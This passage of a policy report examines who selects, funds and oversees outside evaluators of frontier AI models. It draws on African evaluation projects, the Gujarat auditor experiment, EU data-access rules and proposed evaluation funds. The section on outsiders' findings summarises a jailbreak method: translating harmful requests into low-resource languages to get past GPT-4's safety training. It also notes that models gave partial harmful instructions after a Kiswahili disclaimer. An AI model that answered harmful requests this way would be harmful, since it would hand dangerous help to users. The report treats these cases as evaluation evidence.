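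An embedded evaluator could ask about both subjects, but none of the placements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 is known to cover either. A narrow invitation list limits research on bias less, because researchers can do much of it with an ordinary account.

### Shared networks and outlook

Evaluators may also resemble the people they evaluate. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and the evaluators they contract. Kalkar and colleagues draw on *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), which examined AI assurance, the emerging business of checking AI systems, for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), two technology policy organisations.

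Bogen and two colleagues at CDT went further in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026). Kalkar and colleagues quote them as finding "much cultural or social entanglement" between many current evaluators and frontier company employees. The two groups often have the same professional and social networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk. Kalkar and colleagues give no figures, so it is hard to tell whether this describes most evaluators or a well-connected few. Former employers and co-authors are often public, so someone could count these ties.

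A shared outlook among evaluators could affect findings even if no one hides anything. Kalkar and colleagues cite the psychologist Itiel Dror's research on expert judgement to argue that bias can influence what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it. Forensic scientists have had to develop safeguards against this bias because good intentions and expertise didn't prevent it.

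Sharing developers' worries seems more likely to affect which questions evaluators ask than to make them lenient. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe has a strong reason to report an alarming result, and both METR and UK AISI have published reports that must have been unwelcome to developers. But if evaluators and the developer's staff all consider deception the main danger, the evaluators may test for it rigorously and publish the results, while nobody tests how the model treats people applying for benefits.

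Outside evaluators also have networks. Reuel and colleagues worked together in a research coalition, and some of its members had contributed to models or evaluations in the study. They disclosed this and scored everything by the same procedure. Still, replacing one closely connected group with another wouldn't necessarily widen the range of questions evaluators ask.

### Who controls the tests

Even when new people join an evaluation, someone else may decide what they can do. Adan and colleagues studied this with their PAAI framework, which stands for Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence. Power includes control over what to test and how to score it (design authority) and control over the computers, data, funding and model access (infrastructure authority). Access covers the terms on which evaluators can use those resources. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous and suits the place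 it is meant to inform. Independence is whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish, repeat the test and keep going without someone else's approval.

They searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They examined 47 of more than 200 candidate sources in detail and kept 12 projects that met their criteria. Three researchers separately coded every project using public documents, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The table shows the three arrangements they found.

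| Arrangement | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or shared | Others | 4 | None or minimal; not assessed in two |
| Dependent innovation | African team | Others, or none used | 5 | Partial in three; two ran no models |
| Constrained independence | African team | African team, fully or partly | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

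Teams that designed their own evaluations but did not control the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. For example, the African research community Masakhane built Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages. It tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through their ordinary APIs, with free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. Masakhane published independently, but either company could have ended its access.

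The two projects with high independence were small, and neither needed approval from a frontier developer. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied speech recognition using about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. A team at two South African universities studied the sentiment of tweets using its own computers and paid cloud services.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition. They count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team without its own resources can't score highly. They also treat a foundation grant as fully the team's own resource, but a company's free credits as only partly the team's own. This distinction makes sense when the team is testing that company's model, but less sense for Lelapa AI in South Africa, which used free Microsoft credits to build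 and test its own model. Microsoft could have withdrawn the credits, but had no obvious reason to dislike the results.

To check whether these patterns simply reflected a lack of money in Africa, Adan and colleagues also coded three joint testing exercises that an international network of national AI institutes ran in 2024 and 2025. They recorded what each of the ten member institutes did in each exercise, producing 29 records. In every exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

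Kenya's role grew between the two exercises. In February 2025, its institute labelled and analysed Kiswahili answers that Singapore had generated. In July, it built ten new tasks and accompanying tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. There is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise. There is also no record of Canada running one, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either country wanted to run one.

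Kenya's new tasks are some of the best evidence that the make-up of a group changes what it tests. Of the three multilingual safety projects in the African sample, only the one with these tasks included risks defined from African contexts. But Adan and colleagues studied who did the work and did not examine whether Kenya's tasks exposed flaws that the other tasks missed.

The scoring in the July exercise provides more direct evidence. Automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. For those languages, two teams could run the same test on the same model and reach different conclusions if only one had a speaker of the language check the answers.

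Adan and colleagues point out that the scorers worked worst on the languages of those with the least control over the instruments. The February exercise fits this pattern less well, because disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, and Japan was a co-lead. Adan and colleagues accept that the records can't show that the division of authority caused the errors. Difficult languages, poor training data or a weak scoring model could also have caused them.

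The sample also includes only projects that left enough public documentation, and official reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Two of the three exercises also appear among the 12 African projects, so the comparison isn't fully independent. Governments decided how to divide the work in the joint exercises, so that division doesn't show what happens when a developer turns evaluators away.

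### Flaws that outsiders found

Some of the clearest discoveries by people outside the companies also come from testing in languages with little training data. Adan and colleagues cite *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, in which Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's safety training by translating harmful requests into such languages. They needed to send prompts but didn't need access to the model's internals. Adan and colleagues also cite research suggesting that standard safety evaluations rarely test for differences between languages. In the February exercise, models sometimes added a disclaimer in Kiswahili and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

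A well-resourced institute can find some of these problems without local partners. In the network's first exercise, in November 2024, the US institute ran a test in 14 languages and found that a Llama model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of an African role in that analysis. Local knowledge probably matters more for judging whether a scam message would fool someone in Nairobi than for scoring answers to translated exam questions.

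Some outsiders find flaws in the tests themselves. Kenyan authors led by the company Qhala examined the documentation for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. They objected that the test neglected tropical diseases, made Western assumptions about clinical care, and relied on expert opinion over stronger evidence. A model could therefore score well on HealthBench and still give a Kenyan clinic poor advice. The authors needed only public documents for this critique. But they didn't run their proposed alternative, so it is unclear how much the scores would change.

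Members of the public may also notice things that specialists don't. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes a process in which about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives worked out what politically unbiased AI should mean. The process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, and a panel of engineers would be unlikely to come up with the same criteria. The group says its evaluations have consistently revealed failures that conventional red-teaming misses, but it has an interest in saying so, and the claim is hard to judge without results from both methods on the same model.

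The artist Reid Southen, who showed that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images, and the Amazon researchers who found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards also had no formal invitation. In each case, the developer or a contractor may have found the same flaw earlier and kept it confidential, or an invited group might have found it a month later, so these discoveries don't necessarily show that the invited evaluators failed. Public lists of discoveries also leave out flaws that only invited evaluators could find, at least until those evaluators are allowed to publish.

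Open-weight models could help separate the effect of access from the effect of who is testing, because everyone can examine them at the same depth. If outsiders and established groups still reported different flaws in the same open model, unequal access wouldn't be the reason. Comparing open models with closed ones is less informative, because the models and safeguards differ as well as the testers.

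Even that comparison is difficult, because the existing work on open and closed models covers different questions. Masakhane could test closed models for knowledge of African languages because it only had to ask them questions. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Google used herbal remedies from ten African countries to study cultural bias in medical models, partly by analysing the models' internal workings, which outsiders can rarely do with a closed model. None of the study's authors were affiliated with African institutions, so it also shows that people can investigate a local problem from far away if they think to.

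Opening a model to everyone doesn't guarantee that a wide range of people will test it. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders mostly evaluated American models, followed by Chinese ones. The researchers thought this was mainly because those models were popular. An obscure open-weight model may get less scrutiny than a famous closed one. The study's dataset is public and labels each model as open or closed, so researchers could use it to compare how much outside attention each kind receives.

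### What medical research can and can't show

Medical researchers have studied how a company's involvement affects results for much longer than AI researchers have. A Cochrane review, a systematic summary of earlier research, found that studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results and conclusions more often when the manufacturer sponsored them. Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. This is a good reason to expect that ties between AI evaluators and developers could affect results even when the methods look sound.

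The medical results on sponsorship may overstate the problem for AI evaluations. A drug company that pays for a trial may also choose the rival treatment, the dose and the outcomes to measure, whereas an evaluator like METR takes no money from developers and mostly chooses its own methods. The results may also understate the problem, because once a drug is on sale, independent doctors can prescribe it and study its effects whether or not the manufacturer approves, but nobody can buy an unreleased model.

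Findings that favour the developer are also harder to identify in AI than in drug trials, where the company wants its drug to work. A finding that a model is unusually good at hacking may delay its release, but it may also persuade investors and governments that the model is powerful. Anyone adapting the Cochrane comparison to AI would have to decide in advance which results count as favourable.

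The medical evidence applies more directly where the developer pays the evaluator. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the outside evaluators that help them. Medical papers usually disclose their funding, and if every AI evaluation report did the same, researchers could compare paid and unpaid evaluations. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard way to report an evaluation's context, based partly on interviews with evaluators, policy researchers and a government policymaker. If the cards recorded who did the test, who paid, what access the testers had and how long they took, researchers could also separate the effect of money from the effect of access.

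### Does rare expertise justify a narrow pool?

A narrow pool may be right for evaluating catastrophic risks. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen more infectious requires people who understand virology, know what a would-be attacker already has, and can be trusted with a dangerous answer. Few people meet all three requirements. Bringing in 20 groups that lack this knowledge would mostly add false alarms and chances of a leak.

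*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes a similar division of work, with nine criteria for choosing a capable and suitable developer for each evaluation. The options include governments, their contractors, grant-funded outsiders and the AI companies themselves. Under this approach, no single pool would have to suit every evaluation. A government laboratory might write the test for nerve agents, for example, while a university writes the one for bias in hiring.

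The Frontier Model Forum also says that outside assessments can supplement developers' expertise, which implies that developers sometimes lack expertise they need. But it describes the purpose of these assessments largely as confirming evaluations or claims about critical safety capabilities and the measures to contain them. An evaluator hired to confirm a claim starts with the developer's question, and may answer it very well without discovering other questions the developer overlooked.

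Kalkar and colleagues object that arrangements designed for catastrophic risks could become the model for all AI evaluation. They point to a draft bill from Anthropic under which, as they describe it, the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, with thresholds much like those in the Illinois law. Most of the harm that AI does to job applicants or benefits claimants will never come near those thresholds. For such harms, they want evaluation teams that include experts in the relevant field and, where appropriate, the people affected. For example, they suggest that people with disabilities test AI tools in their homes and workplaces. Two of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, which could gain from this broader remit, but judging whether a chatbot works with a screen reader clearly requires different expertise from biosecurity.

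The two kinds of risk also overlap. Suppose a model refuses in English to help with a biological weapon but explains the procedure in Zulu. A team of excellent virologists who test only in English would report that the safeguard works. The team would need a Zulu speaker and someone who would think to include one, but it wouldn't need to be replaced or joined by dozens of new groups.

Even a developer with only a few qualified groups to choose from can pick ones with different training, employers and views about AI, because people who share a rare expertise need not share a social circle.

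## Could someone other than the developer choose the evaluators?

In November 2026, OpenAI decided that Apollo Research was qualified to examine its models, gave Apollo the work, set the terms, and kept the power to redact confidential evidence. Developers usually make all these decisions, but others could make them. One body could decide who qualifies, another could assign evaluators to developers, a common fund could pay the evaluators, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over access and publication. People outside AI have tried most of these arrangements, with mixed results.

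### Who qualifies: the EU's vetted researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets researchers request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. The process has four steps:

1. The researcher applies with a specific project, discloses who funds it, and promises to publish the results free of charge. The application goes to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland. Researchers can also apply through their own country's regulator, which gives an initial opinion and passes the application on.
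2. The regulator in the platform's country decides. As Kalkar and colleagues note, applicants must show that the access and the time they ask for are necessary and proportionate.
3. The security requirements depend on the data. Applicants describe how they will protect what they have asked for, and the regulator can insist on a controlled environment for sensitive material.
4. The regulator sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, on one of two grounds: it doesn't have the data, or access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.

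The platform can't object because it dislikes the topic or the researcher's last paper.

This route opened on 29 October 2025. Regulators can take months over an application and the research takes longer, so it is too early to judge the route by its published results. Platforms may resist, judging by the Commission's enforcement of an easier duty in the same article, which is to let researchers use public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. It had already preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach of the same duty.

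Facebook tried a voluntary scheme in 2018. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One, which they describe in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (2020). A commission of academics chose the research topics, a nonprofit organised peer review of the proposals, and charitable foundations provided the funding. Facebook had no right to approve papers before publication. It gave up most of the decisions that AI developers now make about evaluators, but it still controlled the data.

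Facebook released the main dataset in February 2020, almost two years after announcing the project. Protecting users' privacy had taken much of that time, and some funders had threatened to leave. The dataset covered about 38 million web links that people had shared. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that it had mistakenly left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't detect. A researcher in Italy had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published.

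A regulator might not have noticed the missing users either. But unlike Social Science One, which could only wait or give up, a regulator can set a deadline for access under the Digital Services Act and seek penalties if the platform misses it.

A similar route for frontier models would help the two academics whose university network fails a developer's security check. A regulator could judge their security for one project, and the developer could offer its own machines as an alternative but couldn't simply refuse. The route would also bias the pool towards universities and away from contractors, because applicants must belong to a research organisation. That broadly means one that works on a non-profit basis, reinvests all its profits in research, or has an official public-interest mission. METR might qualify, but Irregular and Accenture probably wouldn't.

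The EU has begun to consider what to require of AI evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about their qualifications and independence. But under the EU's Code of Practice, developers still judge who meets the requirements.

### Who is assigned and who pays: the Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies don't choose their own auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996, the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this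 arrangement for about half of a sample of plants.

The sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put 233 plants in a treatment group, while the other 240 went on hiring auditors as before. The treatment changed four things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plants no longer did.
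- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and took the same measurements again. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not where.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

The researchers also took back-check measurements at control plants, so they could compare auditors' reports with the measured pollution in both groups.

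Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The treatment plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

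Some auditors worked for both treatment and control plants at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the treatment plants. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. If AI evaluation works the same way, changing who hires and pays the existing evaluators could improve honesty more than admitting new ones, though it wouldn't give them expertise they lack.

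The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some of the changes would also be much easier to apply to AI evaluation than others.

Central payment is the easiest to introduce because developers could start paying into a fund immediately. A fixed fee might tempt evaluators to do as little as possible, which is one reason to combine it with checks on their work. Random assignment is harder because AI evaluators differ from one another much more than people who measure smoke emissions do.

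Back-checks would work well for automated tests. A second group could rerun a random sample of the tests on the same saved version of the model and compare the results. The developer would have to keep that version available and give the second group the same access as the first. But rerunning tests won't reveal a flaw that the first group never looked for. To check for missed flaws, the second group would have to run its own search, or someone would have to plant flaws and see who finds them.

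The accuracy bonus is the riskiest change to copy. A factory chimney emits a definite amount of soot, but there is often no agreed answer to how deceptive a model is. Evaluators paid to agree with the back-check would have a reason to use the same methods as their checkers and avoid unusual tests.

The benefits for AI might also be smaller, because nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results as the Gujarat auditors did. The worries are that developers pick lenient evaluators and that evaluators soften their reports to keep their access. Random assignment would reduce both problems, but paying evaluators centrally would change little for METR, which already takes no money from developers.

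### A common fund

Kalkar and colleagues proposed a complete system of this kind in November 2026. It would rely on licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) and divide the developer's current powers among four bodies.

| Body | What it decides | Main limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Designation and oversight body | Which IVOs qualify, and whether their access requests are proportionate | Can't conduct evaluations itself |
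| Fund administrator | Which IVO gets each job, and when to pay it | Neither developers nor IVOs help govern it |
| Arbitration authority | Disputes over access | Must be neutral between the IVO and the company |
| Skilled IVO panel | Gives an independent opinion on contested findings | Had no part in the original evaluation |

The oversight body, or a contractor it trusts, would also check evaluators' security. Developers could then no longer cite their own confidential security judgement to turn an evaluator away. Requirements would depend on an evaluator's size, so a small group could show written protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of hiring a compliance team.

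Developers would provide the money through compulsory fees, paid in advance on a sliding scale. One model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies and is funded by compulsory fees on companies and broker-dealers. Drug companies similarly pay fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products.

To get a job, an IVO would submit a plan stating the question it wants to answer, its methods and the access it needs. An allocation committee would reject plans that were technically weak or insecure, then compare the cost of the rest. If several IVOs qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition, without favouring incumbents. A developer could object to the chosen IVO by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't name the one it preferred.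 The administrator would pay IVOs for completed stages of work, and wouldn't pay them more for finding more failures.

Incumbents would probably still have an advantage, because the committee would also consider the oversight body's reviews of an IVO's earlier work, and a new group wouldn't have any. Part of the fund would pay for training and proficiency tests, which could give newcomers another way to show their ability. The plan would work better if the committee had to accept good test results in place of past reviews.

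Developers have already pooled money voluntarily, though on a small scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors supported a late-2023 safety research fund of more than $10 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so $10 million would pay for 16 to 33 audits. The Meridian Institute, which first managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, so a permanent fund would need a plan for replacing its manager.

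Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a larger funding pool for assessments. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members and provide the first money, which could happen without a new law. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so unless someone else chose the evaluators, the companies would still choose them, only jointly.

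Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what Meta removes from its platforms, is paid from a voluntary fund that only partly protects its members. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust it can't revoke. Independent trustees must consent before a board member's contract ends. Meta therefore can't easily punish a member for one decision, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. An AI fund with the same design would protect an evaluator during a contract but leave the scheme vulnerable when the money ran out.

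### Who settles disputes

Suppose METR asks to study several of OpenAI's training runs and OpenAI offers one. At present METR can accept, refuse or complain publicly. Under the plan from Kalkar and colleagues, the arbitration authority could order OpenAI to allow the wider study if studying one run wouldn't answer METR's question.

An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If customers and regulators treated that as a bad result, a developer couldn't pass an evaluation by withholding unfavorable documents.

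Arbitration would have to be quick. The EU's two 15-day periods add up to about a month, while SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model. A developer could win most disputes over pre-release tests by letting the disputes run past the release date. The two sides would need to settle the terms of access before the model was ready, or a law would have to delay the release until the arbitrator had decided.

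The company could respond to a finding by correcting the problem or explaining why it disagreed, and the IVO would test again. If they still disagreed, the skilled panel would give a second opinion, and anything unresolved would stay in the record. The idea comes from British financial regulation, where the regulator can order an independent expert review at a firm's expense.

The plan is more restrictive about publication. The developer and the oversight body would get the full report, and regulators or courts could see it where they needed to. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations, along with anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. METR can already publish more than this about Anthropic. If the public statement became the most an evaluator could publish, outsiders would learn less, even though the system would protect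 evaluators from developers. A law could avoid this by making the statement a minimum.

### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also tried to agree on terms without waiting for a law. Transluce's *Governance* describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for evaluators' access and independence. Kalkar and colleagues report that it requires evaluators to step aside if they or an immediate family member directly hold shares in the company they are evaluating. They also draw on AEF-1 to recommend that evaluators see a system's intermediate states as well as its final outputs.

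A shared standard such as AEF-1 can strengthen evaluators' bargaining position. If a developer offers one group three days of access and no right to publish, the group can point to the standard, and so can the next group the developer approaches. But developers don't have to accept its terms, and they could hire an evaluator outside the Forum.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard also has gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly ban control by one, and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister works at the company and offers him a much better-paid job halfway through the evaluation.

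Most of these gaps look fixable. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing, and the Forum could add a rule on job offers. Bak-Coleman raises a more serious objection, that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access as leverage. Declarations of interest can't fix that while the developer decides whom to invite next time. If a fund assigned evaluators instead, pleasing the developer would no longer win them the next job.

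### Are evaluators interchangeable?

In Gujarat, any qualified auditor could measure any plant's emissions. AI evaluators are more specialized, so a lottery might assign SecureBio to test for deception and Apollo to test for dangerous biological capabilities, which would waste the little time they get.

A separate panel for each specialty would solve this where there are enough groups. The fund could draw a biology evaluator from one panel and a hacking evaluator from another. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise approve IVOs for particular kinds of work, and would let several groups form a consortium if no single group had all the necessary skills.

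The size of each panel matters a lot. If one of a panel's four groups is lenient, a developer with a free choice could use that group for three releases in a row, while the chance of independent random draws producing the same result would be only 1 in 64 (0.25³). With two groups on the panel, one of them lenient, the chance would be 1 in 8, and with only one group the lottery would be pointless. In a very small specialty, training a second group or having a group from a neighbouring field check the work would therefore help more than a lottery.

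Changing evaluators frequently also loses useful knowledge. A group on its third visit knows which internal records exist and which staff to ask, and it may notice when something is missing. But it may also have grown comfortable with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotation to reduce familiarity bias and the risk of capture. The fund could keep a group for two or three evaluations and then replace it, with a short overlap so the new group can learn from the old one.

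Mixed appointment is a compromise in which the developer and the fund each pick an evaluator to test the same model. The developer could keep an evaluator it trusts, and the public could compare the reports. If the developer's evaluator has a 20% chance of finding a flaw and the fund's has a 50% chance, and their mistakes are independent, at least one finds it 60% of the time. Two evaluators like the developer's would find it 36% of the time. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter from September, asks developers to embed several organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. Using more than one evaluator costs more and exposes the model to more people, so it makes most sense for the riskiest models.

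Even a fair lottery can only pick groups that are on its list. Reserving a quarter of all places for new evaluators would help, but the rule would need a careful definition of "new". Of the seven arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, at least five went to organisations that had worked with the same developer before. If the other two counted as new, the developers would already have met a 25% quota without admitting any university labs. Reserving places for groups that have never had special access from any frontier developer would do more to open the pool.

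### Could someone capture the central body?

If a central body, such as a single fund, chose the evaluators, whoever controlled it could bias every evaluation at once. At present, a group that OpenAI dislikes may still get to evaluate Anthropic's models, but a central body could exclude that group from evaluating any developer's models.

The PCAOB, also the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want, shows that compulsory fees and formal independence aren't enough. Its employees gave the accounting firm KPMG confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of those involved had moved to KPMG or hoped to. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to settle charges over the leaks and over cheating on its internal training exams.

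An AI body would have similar trouble finding experts with no ties to the people they oversee. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked at the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations and found overlapping staff, advisers and donors, many of them linked to AI companies or effective altruism. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and the chief executive of another member, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. He makes an exception for some members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Such ties don't show that anyone has altered a finding, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small. But if the Forum's members ran the fund, they would decide whether to give work to one another.

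Moving the body into government would replace this risk with a political one. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that insulating the body from political shifts may be wise, and note that it could be a nonprofit, like the organization that accredits American engineering degrees. They would give the allocation committee fixed terms and recusal rules, and have an outside auditor check the fund every year. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which might gain a role in such a system, so the conflict-of-interest rules should apply to them too.

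A public lottery would also limit what a captured body could do. Officials could still keep a critic off the panel, but they couldn't quietly steer important jobs away from a critic who was already on it. If the body had to publish its panels and give reasons for refusals, outsiders could check how it chose panel members. Mixed appointment would help too, because a developer could still hire a group that the central body had unfairly ignored.

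### What if the developer refuses?

None of these bodies could do much if a developer refused to take part. The Gujarat researchers could reassign auditors because the law already required every plant in the sample to have an audit. Frontier developers have no such duty in most places. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's members use outside assessments "where appropriate", and the members decide when that is.

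A legal duty to be audited may not be enough either, if it falls on the organisation that uses the system and not on the developer. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data from its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency failed to supply it completely or on time. A hospital or benefits office that uses a frontier model would have the same problem, so a law would need to require the developer to share information with the evaluator.

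Governments could put some pressure on developers without a general law. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of public contracts, especially in health and defence. A government could add a condition that the developer not choose the auditor. This would mainly affect companies that want federal business.

Developers could also give up the choice voluntarily. Anthropic has said that funding for embedded evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but it hasn't promised to let those funders choose the evaluators. It could try giving up the choice for one evaluator place by publishing the security requirements, having an outside panel draw one group at random from all that meet them, and giving that group the same publication rights as METR.
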